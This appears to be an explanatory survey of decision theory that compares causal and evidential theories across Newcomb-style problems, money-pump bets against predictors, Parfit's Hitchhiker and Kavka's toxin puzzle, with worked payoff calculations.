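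Causal theorists can accept that riches are relevant to rationality. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent's choices create in the long run, not how much she has. By that standard, Blue's choices are worse than Green's. But a one-boxer won't accept the standard, because it counts only what a choice causes. Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) defends the view that the argument from riches does not resolve the debate. That seems right, because to decide which agents to compare, we already need a view about whether the box's contents are part of an agent's circumstances or part of what her choice achieves.

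### The smoking lesion

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, describes Newcomb problems in *Decision* as cases in which acts are mere symptoms of conditions the agent would promote or prevent if she could. In the best-known medical example, the smoking lesion, we imagine that a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and that smoking does not cause cancer.

Suppose half the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 90% smoke and 80% get cancer. Of those who don't, 10% smoke and 5% get cancer. Within each group, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often. In the population as a whole, 72.5% of smokers get cancer but only 12.5% of non-smokers do. The smokers' worse health doesn't show that they chose badly. A woman who enjoys smoking has an 80% risk of cancer if she has the lesion and a 5% risk if she doesn't, and quitting won't change her risk.

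Few philosophers on either side would advise her to give up smoking. One-boxers therefore need to explain why correlation should count in Newcomb's problem but not here. Many use the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. Like the drinker who notices his craving, the woman can feel her desire to smoke. If lighting a cigarette then gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion, EDT permits her to smoke. It similarly recommends two-boxing in the eye-colour case because, as Wells notes, the agent knows the colour of her own eyes.

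Eells thought the defence worked for Newcomb's problem as well. As Isaacs and Levinstein explain his account, the prediction and the choice both result from the agent's beliefs and desires. If she can feel which way these incline her before she acts, the choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT recommends two-boxing too. Isaacs and Levinstein are unsure whether this works.

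Whether noticing an impulse removes the correlation between choice and prediction depends on what the predictor can detect. If it can detect only a greedy impulse, an agent who notices that impulse in herself learns nothing more about the prediction by going on to take both boxes. But if it can foresee where her deliberation will end, including how she responds to her own impulses, noticing them won't remove the correlation. The smoking lesion doesn't depend on her reasoning in this way, so a one-boxer can consistently smoke.

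### Profiles, scans and simulations

The tickle defence suggests that EDT's advice depends on the predictor's method. Imagine a predictor that fills the box for nurses and leaves it empty for economists, because nurses have usually taken one box in the past. An economist who knows the method gains no evidence about the box's contents by taking one box, because she already knows her profession. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend taking two boxes. The student whose landlord judges her by earlier tenants is in a similar position. But if an agent doesn't know which profile the predictor has put her in, her choice may be evidence about it, and EDT may recommend one-boxing.

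A brain scan can reveal things that the agent can't observe in herself, so an evidential agent will one-box if her choice is good enough evidence about what the scan found. A causal agent treats a scan the same way as a profile and takes both boxes.

A simulation may be different even for a causal agent. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of her that has the same experiences, and fills the box if the copy takes one box. She can't then be sure that she isn't the copy. Let s be her probability that she is, and suppose that whichever she is, she wants the original to be rich. If she is the copy, one-boxing causes the original to receive an extra $1,000,000. If she is the original, it costs $1,000. One-boxing has the better expected effects when

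1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

This holds whenever s is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so even a slight suspicion is enough. The calculation assumes that the copy is conscious, or at least reasons as she does from the same evidence, and that it cares what happens to the original. It does not apply to an agent who knows that the predictor used a scan or a questionnaire, or who knows for some other reason that she is the original.

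Kment thinks that what matters is whether the past has already settled what the agent will do. He relies on a bet devised by Ahmed. An agent who is certain that determinism is true must either raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that she will keep it down. The payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
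|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

She can't affect yesterday or the laws, and raising her arm leaves her $9 better off whether P is true or false, so standard versions of CDT tell her to raise it. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down, and concludes that an agent should assess each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts she can't influence.

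Under this rule, she should take one box in Newcomb's problem if she is certain that such facts determine her choice, and both boxes if she is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, she should take a weighted average of the evidential and causal assessments. The predictor's accuracy alone doesn't show that such facts determine her choice, since someone with a strong tendency to one-box may be easy to predict and still be able to take both boxes.

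Kment has to restrict the dominance principle to get this result, and many causal theorists would reject that restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Howard Sobel, defends the opposite view, that the argument for two-boxing holds even if the prediction is certain to be correct. The agent who takes one box gets her million, but she would still have done better by taking both.

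### Is the predictor fair?

Gibbard and Harper's reply makes the predictor sound prejudiced against rational people. One-boxers can answer that the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their theory of rationality. A committed two-boxer would find the million if the predictor foresaw that she would take one box by mistake or to please her mother.

We can test this by asking whether two agents who would make the same choice for different reasons always get the same treatment. Schwarz's dinner fails the test, because a guest with a record of endorsing EDT gets the bad menu whatever she would choose from it. The eye-colour case also fails, because a green-eyed one-boxer does not get the million. Newcomb's problem passes if the predictor is perfect. A predictor that relies on an imperfect sign, such as Wells's neural property, will sometimes treat two one-boxers differently,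 but these are errors, and a better predictor would make fewer of them. The observer who looks for blue eyes could learn to identify them perfectly and would still ignore how people choose.

A causal theorist can accept all this and still take both boxes. A predictor that treats everyone who would choose alike in the same way has still finished its work by the time she chooses, so its fairness gives her no way to earn the million now. What it rewards is her being about to one-box at the time of the prediction, and the act itself comes too late. One-boxers reply that being about to one-box is worth nothing as a description of someone who then takes both boxes, so she can't have the favourable prediction reliably without usually performing the act. (Functional decision theorists go further and count the prediction among the things that her decision controls.)

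The difference also matters for ordinary predictors. An employer who turns down an honest applicant because of his accent is unfair by this test, and the applicant can reasonably say that the way he makes choices is not to blame. If she turns down another applicant because she can see that he will steal when nobody is watching, she has judged him by what he would do. If he is a causal agent, he can complain only that by the time he is alone with the till, being honest won't change her opinion of him.

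## Bets against a predictor that the causal agent could decline

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet on which a causal agent loses money even though she was free to refuse it. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this bet is harder to dismiss than the question "why ain'cha rich?". A two-boxer who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 can say that the million was never within her reach, and she is still richer than when she arrived, but she has no such excuse for losing money on a bet she could have refused. Any theory earns less than some rival in a problem that rewards people for following the rival, but such a problem doesn't usually make anyone give up money she could have kept. Causal theorists can also dismiss Newcomb's problem because nobody is likely to face it, whereas a predictor who can make money from causal agents has a reason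 to look for them.

### The seller's offer

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer knows the rules, cares only about his average winnings, and has no way to choose at random.

| Seller's prediction | Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds |
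|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

A causal agent treats the contents as fixed. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities, before he chooses, for the three predictions in the table. They add up to 1. Box 1 holds money unless she expected him to buy it, so its chance of holding money is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the chance is p₀ + p₁. Adding the two gives

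(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1

The two boxes' chances of holding $3 add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a chance of one half or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, which is $0.50 more than its price, so causal decision theory tells him to buy it. It still tells him to buy if he is sure that the seller expects him to refuse, because p₀ is then 1, both boxes seem full, and he expects a $2 profit from either.

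On average, though, he loses money. Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that she foresaw it and left that box empty, so the box he paid $1 for is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75. An evidential agent takes this into account and buys nothing. The causal agent also values the box at $0.75 once he has paid, because his purchase is then evidence about the prediction, and he could foresee before paying that he would regret buying it.

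The seller can still profit with much less accuracy if she lowers the prize. Suppose she is right only 55% of the time and uses $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he takes is worth 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. Being this predictable does not seem to stop someone from following CDT, though a causal theorist might say it does. A seller who had the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly, and it would be strange if that alone prevented the program from following the theory.

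### Paying to avoid the offer

In a second version, the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller predicts his choice on Sunday and will offer him the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will accept this offer, and he can't commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

He would lose nothing by refusing both offers. But a causal agent knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He judges that purchase as an onlooker would, because it is still a future event like any other. He expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many regard accepting one as a sign of irrationality. The problem seems to come from Tuesday's choice, since even an evidential agent would pay on Monday if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

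A causal agent also changes his mind in Newcomb's problem. He would pay to commit to one-boxing before the prediction, but he takes both boxes after it. He can justify the change because the commitment could have affected the contents of the box and the later choice can't. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no prediction occurs between Monday and Tuesday in their case, since the seller made hers on Sunday. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, blames losses like this on the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, from which they ignore evidence that any observer could use.

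The buyer could instead follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would then never pay the $0.20, because planning to refuse both offers is better. But he would still buy a box in the original offer, where he has only one choice to make. This rule also lets an unrelated earlier choice change what an agent should do, which is odd. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On one reading of the rule, she should one-box on Saturday because she would have committed herself to that on Thursday. If she had no decision to make about the peppermint, she should take both boxes.

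### When deciding changes the decision

Many causal theorists reply that the buyer shouldn't rely on the beliefs he had before he began deliberating. If he finds himself leaning towards box 1, he has evidence that the seller expected him to buy it, and box 2 starts to look better. Gibbard and Harper illustrated this kind of instability with a story about a man in Damascus who learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book, based on reliable predictions, names either Damascus or Aleppo, and the man will die if he is in the city it names. Whichever city he is inclined to choose, he has reason to think the book names it, so he would rather be in the other.

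Brian Skyrms modelled such deliberation as a process over time, which Armendt (2019) explains in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. At each moment the agent calculates expected utilities from his current beliefs. He becomes more confident that he will do whatever looks better than his present prospects, adjusts his beliefs about the world to match, and calculates again. Under plausible assumptions, the man in Damascus eventually thinks he is equally likely to go to either city. Neither then looks better, and he has to break the tie somehow. Armendt argues that a rational choice should be based on all the relevant beliefs the agent has when he makes it. Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have also built versions of CDT on Skyrms's model, known as deliberational versions.

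If the buyer's beliefs settle in this way, he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box. But the chances that the boxes hold money still add up to at least 1, so each box looks worth at least $1.50. He breaks the tie and buys one. This is a good purchase if the seller can't foresee how he breaks ties. If she can foresee it 75% of the time, he loses $0.25 on average, just as he did before he deliberated.

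In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz prefers a stricter rule, under which an act must have the highest expected utility at the moment the agent chooses it. None of the buyer's options satisfies this rule, because deciding on one box makes the other look better, and deciding to buy nothing makes both look full. He should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than an evidential agent, and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday.

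If she can predict it, no choice is stable, and neither is any state of indecision. Schwarz thinks refusing both boxes is then intuitively better than buying one, but he can understand the view that no option is either permissible or forbidden. On that view, the theory gives the buyer no guidance when the seller is most dangerous to him, and paying the $0.20 makes sense if he thinks he will buy a box on Tuesday.

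Other causal theorists look for a rule whose advice doesn't shift as the agent makes up her mind. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that no plausible rule of this kind satisfies Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, this principle tells an agent to prefer one option to another if she would prefer it whether or not some event occurs. The principle is awkward for a causal theorist to give up, because the case for taking both boxes has much the same form.

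A more cautious buyer might consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. He would then buy nothing, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The drawback is that he sometimes turns down two bets even though he is sure that at least one of them would win.

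### Tossing a coin

A buyer profits on average if he chooses between the boxes with a coin toss that the seller can't predict. If she expects him to buy a box, one box holds $3, and the toss gives him an even chance of getting it for $1. But CDT never gives him a reason to prefer tossing the coin. When the boxes look equally good, he is indifferent between tossing and taking box 1. If he always breaks ties by taking box 1, he still follows CDT, and the seller can exploit him.

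Schwarz's *Dicing with death* discusses Ahmed's version of the Damascus story, in which the man can pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin choose the city. Paying reduces his risk of dying from near certainty to one half. But if he is undecided, he already thinks he has an even chance of surviving in either city, so CDT seems to tell him not to pay.

The seller can also penalise the buyer for tossing the coin, by watching him and emptying both boxes if she sees him do it. Tossing then causes a loss, so a causal agent chooses without the coin and is as predictable as before. If he randomises in his head, she would have to detect that, but Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think this less realistic than predicting his choice. Armendt, who defends CDT, also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it.

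### Newcomb Insurance

Some causal theorists accept that their theory can lead to a loss over several choices, and deny that this makes any of the choices irrational. Ahmed had challenged this view with a two-stage problem called Newcomb Insurance. The clear box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on the prediction. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Her totals are:

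| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, bets it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-boxes, bets it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-boxes, bets it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-boxes, bets it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

At the second stage, a causal agent trusts the predictor and bets that it was right. She foresees this at the first stage, so she one-boxes if she is confident that the predictor expected one-boxing, and two-boxes if she is confident it expected two-boxing. If she two-boxes, she gets a guaranteed $25 when she could have had a guaranteed $75. If she one-boxes, the opposite choice at both stages would have paid $50 more, whatever the prediction was.

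Causal theorists reject one-boxing in the original problem because the one-boxer knows that she could do better. Ahmed argues that if this objection is good against a single choice, it is also good against a sequence of choices. An evidential agent one-boxes and bets that the prediction was right, but she never relied on the objection.

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* answers that the agent never gets to choose a whole row of the table. When she chooses boxes, she can't directly control her later bet, so she should treat it like another person's act. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma may each do the best they can, even though both would have done better by cooperating. Weirich's (2015) review of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* similarly distinguishes direct control over an act from indirect control over a sequence. On this view, the agent bets that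 the prediction was right when she makes the two choices in turn. That is a drawback, because dominance would rule out the bet if she made both choices at once, and she learns nothing relevant between them.

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, considers a variant in which the agent really loses money. The clear box holds $10, and the opaque box holds $50 if the predictor expected one-boxing and a $50 debt if it expected two-boxing. The bets are the same. A causal agent who thinks the $50 and the debt equally likely values one-boxing at −$25 and two-boxing at −$15, given how she will bet later. She takes both boxes, bets that the prediction was right and loses $15 for certain. One-boxing and betting that the prediction was wrong would have gained $25 for certain. Although Spencer rejects CDT, he thinks both of her choices are rational. Her later self knows which boxes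 she took, so it has different beliefs about the prediction, and the two selves are in a prisoner's dilemma.

His own objection uses a case in which the two selves agree. An agent can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2, which has an envelope containing $40 and two boxes containing $100 between them. If the predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, it put all $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. In Room 2, a causal agent always values one of the boxes at $50 or more, so she takes a box, and it is nearly always empty. Knowing this, she enters Room 1 and gives up a certain $40 for $35. Yet both selves think the envelope and the box that looks better are each worth more than $35. A conflict between selves also can't explain why the buyer pays $0.20 on Monday, since on both days he expects to gain at least $0.50 from the box that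 looks better.

In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon replies that a causal agent who dislikes risk can take the envelope, and that Spencer's sequential version adds no difficulty. Solomon accepts that risk-aversion can't fully answer such cases. Risk-aversion doesn't help the seller's customer, who is assumed to care only about his average winnings.

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a case in which a causal agent pays to change her choice. Three boxes, A, B and C, stand in a circle. A predictor with 80% accuracy has left nothing in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the next box around the circle, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. She names box A, and an assistant offers to swap it for B for a $60 fee, with no further changes allowed. There is a 90% chance that the predictor expected A or B, and in either case B is worth $100 more than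 A. Otherwise B is worth $200 less. On average B is worth $70 more than A, so a causal agent pays the $60. But the box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, and she could have named B for free at the start.

Gallow doesn't think the causal agent can blame the predictor for her loss, because someone who refused to swap would do better in the same environment. He accepts the loss as a tragedy of the commons among the agent's successive selves, who can't bind one another. Schwarz disagrees, because both selves want to maximize the same total, and people with a common aim don't create such tragedies. He thinks the case does resemble Newcomb's problem. The predictor foresees that a causal agent will swap, so it puts the bill in the box she names first, and it leaves an evidential agent's first box empty.

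Evidential agents lose money over time in other cases. Weatherson (2024) presents one in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* and argues that, for almost any two theories, there are cases where each does better on average than the other. But a causal theorist who dismisses losses over a sequence of choices must do so consistently. As Gallow points out, she then cannot use Wells's argument against EDT, which also relies on such a loss. She must still explain the seller's original offer, in which the buyer makes only one choice.

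## Parfit's Hitchhiker

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the predictor is a motorist who wants to know whether a stranger will pay her for a lift. Her motive is more ordinary than that of Newcomb's predictor, who gives away a million dollars for no obvious reason, or that of the seller with the two boxes, who profits from causal agents' mistakes.

### The breakdown in the desert

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there. He can't pay her now, so he promises her a great reward once she has taken him home. But he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he would break the promise. The driver can tell that he is lying, and she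 leaves him in the desert for the night.

Parfit calls a person who can't deceive others "transparent", and one who never does what he believes will be worse for himself "never self-denying". Parfit was discussing the self-interest theory, on which it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you, but a causal agent who cares only about his own welfare would also be never self-denying. Parfit contrasts the hitchhiker with a thief who often gets caught and would be better off if he didn't steal. The hitchhiker always does what is best for him among the acts open to him, but he spends the night in the desert because of his disposition, which the driver can see.

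Deciding in the desert to pay would get the hitchhiker home and do him no harm, but Parfit argues that he can't make that decision. The hitchhiker knows that he will be better off not paying, and that he never does what is worse for him. So he knows that he won't pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. This is true even though nothing will stop him from paying when the time comes. In the same way, a man who is certain that he will sleep until noon tomorrow can't decide to get up at six, even if nothing will hold him in bed.

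Lewis said that someone still deliberating can't be certain what she will do. The hitchhiker's certainty is compatible with this, because it concerns a choice he will face later. He predicts that choice as an onlooker would, just as the buyer on Monday predicts his purchase on Tuesday.

A hitchhiker who wrongly believed that he would pay could get home without paying. He could sincerely decide to pay, the driver would trust him, and he would change his mind at his front door. Parfit rules this out by assuming that the hitchhiker would not believe he would pay unless it were true. Then anyone who can decide to pay is not someone who never does what is worse for himself. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, the driver is an expert on facial expressions. She guards against the same mistake by asking whether the hitchhiker has really thought through what he will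 do, and whether he expects to think differently in the city. She needs to ask because his face shows, at best, what he believes he will do, and that predicts what he will do only if he knows himself well.

### A $1,000 fare

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a version with higher stakes and a fallible driver. The hitchhiker is dying. The driver will take him to the city only if he agrees to visit a cash machine there and give her $1,000. She has no way to make him pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

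Once an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) reaches the city, he is safe whether or not he pays. Refusing leaves him $1,000 better off, so he refuses. He can work this out in the desert, so even there he knows that he will refuse. He still tells the driver that he will pay, because there is a small chance that she will believe him, but she probably drives away.

Let death count as zero, so that a free rescue is worth $1,000,000 and a rescue with a fare is worth $999,000. Suppose also that the driver recognises honest promises as reliably as lies. Someone who would pay then expects

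0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

and someone who would not pay expects

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

A causal agent accepts both figures. If he could turn himself into a payer before the driver looked at him, he would value the change at $979,010. But in the city he is comparing $999,000 with $1,000,000, and he can no longer influence the driver's decision.

If a hundred payers and a hundred non-payers break down, about 99 of the payers and one of the non-payers will reach the city. The non-payer will be $1,000 richer than any of the payers. Refusing to pay therefore looks better if we compare only the people who reached the city, but paying looks better if we include everyone who broke down in the desert. A causal theorist can argue that a choice made in the city should depend on how people in the city fare, just as she compares players of Newcomb's game who found the same thing in the box. But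 she can't so easily say that the driver has set out to reward irrational people, because the driver just wants to receive $1,000 and avoids passengers who won't pay.

### How good the driver must be

Let B be the value of the rescue and c the fare, and let p and q be the chances that the driver takes a payer and a non-payer. It is better to be a payer when

p(B − c) > qB

This is the same as (p − q)B > pc. In other words, the extra chance of rescue has to be worth more than the fare that a payer can expect to hand over. With B at $1,000,000 and c at $1,000, the averages are:

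| Payers she takes | Non-payers she takes | Payer's average | Non-payer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| 60% | 40% | $599,400 | $400,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 100% | 100% | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the driver is equally accurate about both kinds of people, q is 1 − p, and the condition becomes

p > B/(2B − c)

This comes to 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. The threshold in Newcomb's problem was slightly higher, at 50.05%, because a one-boxer gives up the thousand even when the box is empty, whereas the hitchhiker pays only if he gets his lift.

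Arbital points out that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces creates the problem if the hitchhiker values the change in his chance of survival at more than $1,000. The accuracy required depends on the stakes, which are lower in Parfit's own story, where the man only has to spend a night in the desert. If a lift home is worth $1,500 to him and the reward is $1,000, the driver must be right more than 75% of the time before it is better to be a payer. In ordinary dealings, where the service is often worth only a little more than its price, a predictor may have to be very good.

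### Why an evidential agent also refuses

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because the choice is evidence about what is in a closed box. In the city, the hitchhiker already knows that the driver rescued him, so paying would give him no further evidence about the rescue and would only leave him $1,000 poorer. An evidential agent would therefore also refuse to pay. He foresees this in the desert and probably dies there.

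The two theories disagree again if he has to choose before he learns what the driver has decided. Suppose she has read his face and made up her mind but hasn't told him. He must now irrevocably instruct his bank either to send her $1,000 if she takes him to the city or to send her nothing. She based her decision on which instruction she thought he would give, and she is right 99% of the time. An evidential agent tells the bank to pay, because he expects $989,010 if he does and $10,000 if he doesn't. A causal agent assigns some probability r to her having decided to take him. Paying is then worth 999,000r and not paying is worth 1,000,000r, so he tells the bank not to pay.

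### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hitchhiker with the transparent Newcomb problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher. The agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) states that the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box upon seeing the million there. Under both CDT and EDT, she should take both boxes.

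If she sees an empty box, she takes the other box's $1,000. The outcomes then correspond one to one:

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor does not trust the agent | $0 | $1,000 |
| Predictor trusts the agent, who gives up $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor trusts the agent, who keeps the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Every figure on the right is $1,000 higher than the figure to its left. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which option is better, so the condition p(B − c) > qB applies to both problems. With a 99% accurate predictor, people who would leave the thousand behind average $990,010, and people who would take it average $11,000.

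In each case, the predictor judges what someone would do in a situation that may never arise. A driver who leaves a man in the desert never learns what the man would have done in the city, and a predictor that leaves the box empty never sees what the agent would have done with a full one. If they are too suspicious, their own experience won't correct them, because they only see how the people they trusted behave.

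An evidential agent would leave the thousand behind if she ranked whole plans, such as "take one box if the second is full", before she looked. On the more usual reading of EDT, she instead ranks acts, using everything she knows at the time.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some philosophers have the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay but that the agent with transparent boxes should take both. They suggest that the two stories emphasise different things, a death in the desert in one and visible money in the other, and that the first also has moral overtones, since a man who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved his life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. (Functional decision theory, which they propose, tells the agent to give up the $1,000 in both cases, because the predictor has modelled her decision procedure.)

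The moral difference may be more than a matter of presentation, though. CDT does not require selfishness. If the hitchhiker would mind breaking his word to the driver more than losing $1,000, paying has the better effects, and a causal agent pays. He can honestly say in the desert that he will pay, and he survives. The same man could consistently take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because he has made no promise to the predictor. The problems are equivalent only for an agent who doesn't care about promises or gratitude. Such an agent is hard to keep in mind when judging what the hitchhiker should do, so the intuition that he should pay is weaker evidence against CDT.

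### The toxin puzzle

The driver cares whether she gets her money, but in Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle, the other party cares only about what the agent intends. In the version in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024), a billionaire tells an agent on Monday that she will receive $1,000,000 if, by Tuesday, she intends to drink a toxin on Thursday. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain-scanning lie detector checks her intention on Tuesday, and if she passes, the money reaches her account on Wednesday. She keeps it whether or not she drinks the toxin.

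She can see on Monday that by Thursday she will either have the money or not, and that drinking would only make her ill. Kavka thought that reasons limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe, so she can't intend to drink something that she will have good reason not to drink. Parfit's hitchhiker can't decide to pay because he knows that he won't. Usually both explanations apply, but sometimes only one does. If someone knows she will drink the toxin out of stubbornness, Parfit's explanation doesn't apply to her, but Kavka's does, because she still has no good reason to drink it.

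Wapner calculates the expected payoffs when the detector is fallible. Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $100,000, and the detector accepts 90% of true statements and catches 80% of lies. An agent who intends to drink and says so can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $800,000. One who doesn't intend to drink but claims that she does can expect 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000. Intending to drink has the higher expected payoff, but Wapner concludes that a rational agent cannot form that intention. All she can do is lie and hope that the detector makes a mistake, which is also the best course in the desert for a hitchhiker who follows causal decision theory.

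These calculations assume that an agent who intends to drink the toxin does so even if the detector wrongly failed her and she got nothing. If the prize is M, the illness costs T and the detector is right with probability p, she expects pM − T. The hitchhiker expects p(B − c), which is slightly better because he doesn't owe a fare if the driver leaves him behind. With a prize of $1,000,000, a cost of $1,000 and a detector equally accurate about truths and lies, the threshold for the toxin puzzle is 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem. Wapner estimates that current lie detection is roughly 70% to 80% accurate, which would be well above this threshold, but warns that its accuracy is difficult to determine.

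The two cases also differ in whether a change of mind wrongs anyone. If the agent sincerely intends on Tuesday to drink but decides on Thursday not to, she has still earned the million and nobody has any complaint. A hitchhiker who sincerely intends to pay but later decides not to has cheated the driver, even though the driver was right about his intention.

Wapner makes a comparison with golf. A player's follow-through comes after the ball has gone and can't affect its flight, but a golfer who knows that she won't follow through can't make the right swing. The comparison explains why the act and the earlier state go together, but it doesn't give a causal agent any reason to finish the swing if she could stop without penalty once the ball was in the air.

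### Which changes save the causal agent

The hitchhiker's chances improve if the driver can take him to court. Suppose that a court would order him to pay the $1,000 plus $500 in costs, and that she would win with probability w. Refusing then costs him $1,500w on average, so he pays if w is more than two-thirds. In that case he can honestly promise to pay, and the driver doesn't need to read his face. But he also has to believe that she would sue. Arbital's driver asks for an honest promise because she doesn't want to deal with small claims court. If suing would cost her more than she could expect to recover, a selfish driver won't sue, and a hitchhiker who knows this won't pay.

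A driver who crosses the same desert every week may save him without any contract. Suppose that after each lift there is a probability h that he will break down in her path again, and that she keeps rescuing him as long as he has always paid. If he continues to pay, his future lifts are worth

h(B − c) + h²(B − c) + … = h(B − c)/(1 − h)

If he cheats her once, he saves c and gets no more lifts. Paying is at least as good when h(B − c)/(1 − h) ≥ c, which simplifies to h ≥ c/B. With a $1,000 fare and a life worth $1,000,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of needing her again is enough. The inequality h ≥ c/B is also the condition for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with T equal to B, R equal to B − c and P equal to zero.

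It matters that neither the hitchhiker nor the driver knows which lift will be the last. If they did, the hitchhiker would plan not to pay for that one, and a driver who reads faces would see this and leave him there, however many fares he had paid before. By backward induction, he wouldn't pay for any earlier lift either. Doubt about a player's character can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, but this driver has no such doubt about the hitchhiker.

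Now suppose the driver can't read faces and has only a list of people who have failed to pay for earlier lifts. A causal agent who has long expected to need lifts will have paid for earlier ones to stay off the list, which causes her to trust him and take him. In the city he pays if he may need a clean record again. If he is emigrating tomorrow, he keeps the $1,000 and ends up better off than an honest man would have been.

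If the driver has no list either, she can only go by how strangers usually behave. Suppose the detour costs her $200. If more than a fifth of strangers pay the $1,000, she gains on average by picking them up, so she takes everybody. Then p and q are both 1, and the causal agent ends up $1,000 better off than the payers, whose honesty got him the lift. If fewer than a fifth pay, she takes nobody, and even those who would have paid die.

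A good liar can also survive. By the condition above, he does better than an honest man if q is greater than p(1 − c/B). If the driver takes 99% of payers, and a life is at stake for a payment of $1,000, he has to fool her more than 98.9% of the time. Someone who fooled her 98% of the time would expect $980,000, which is $9,010 less than a payer would. If the lift is worth only $1,500, he does better than an honest man by fooling her more than 33% of the time. A mediocre liar may therefore benefit from lying to get small favours but be worse off than an honest person when his life depends on being believed. Nothing he does in the city can make him more convincing to the driver, so any practice at lying has to come before the breakdown.

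Parfit recognised that the best thing for a self-interested person may be to seem trustworthy without being so. He considered agreements in which each member of a group promises to make a sacrifice if the others promise too, and each gains more from the others' keeping their promises than he loses by keeping his own. The others will exclude anyone they know would never act against his own interest. Someone who only appears trustworthy can join, keep the promises that people will check, and secretly break some of the others. But Parfit thought that many people can't lie convincingly, and that cheap, accurate lie detectors might make this true of more people. If nobody could deceive anyone else directly, each person would do better to become trustworthy, that is, disposed to keep a promise even when he believes that keeping it will be worse for him.

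## Is it rational to act on a profitable disposition?

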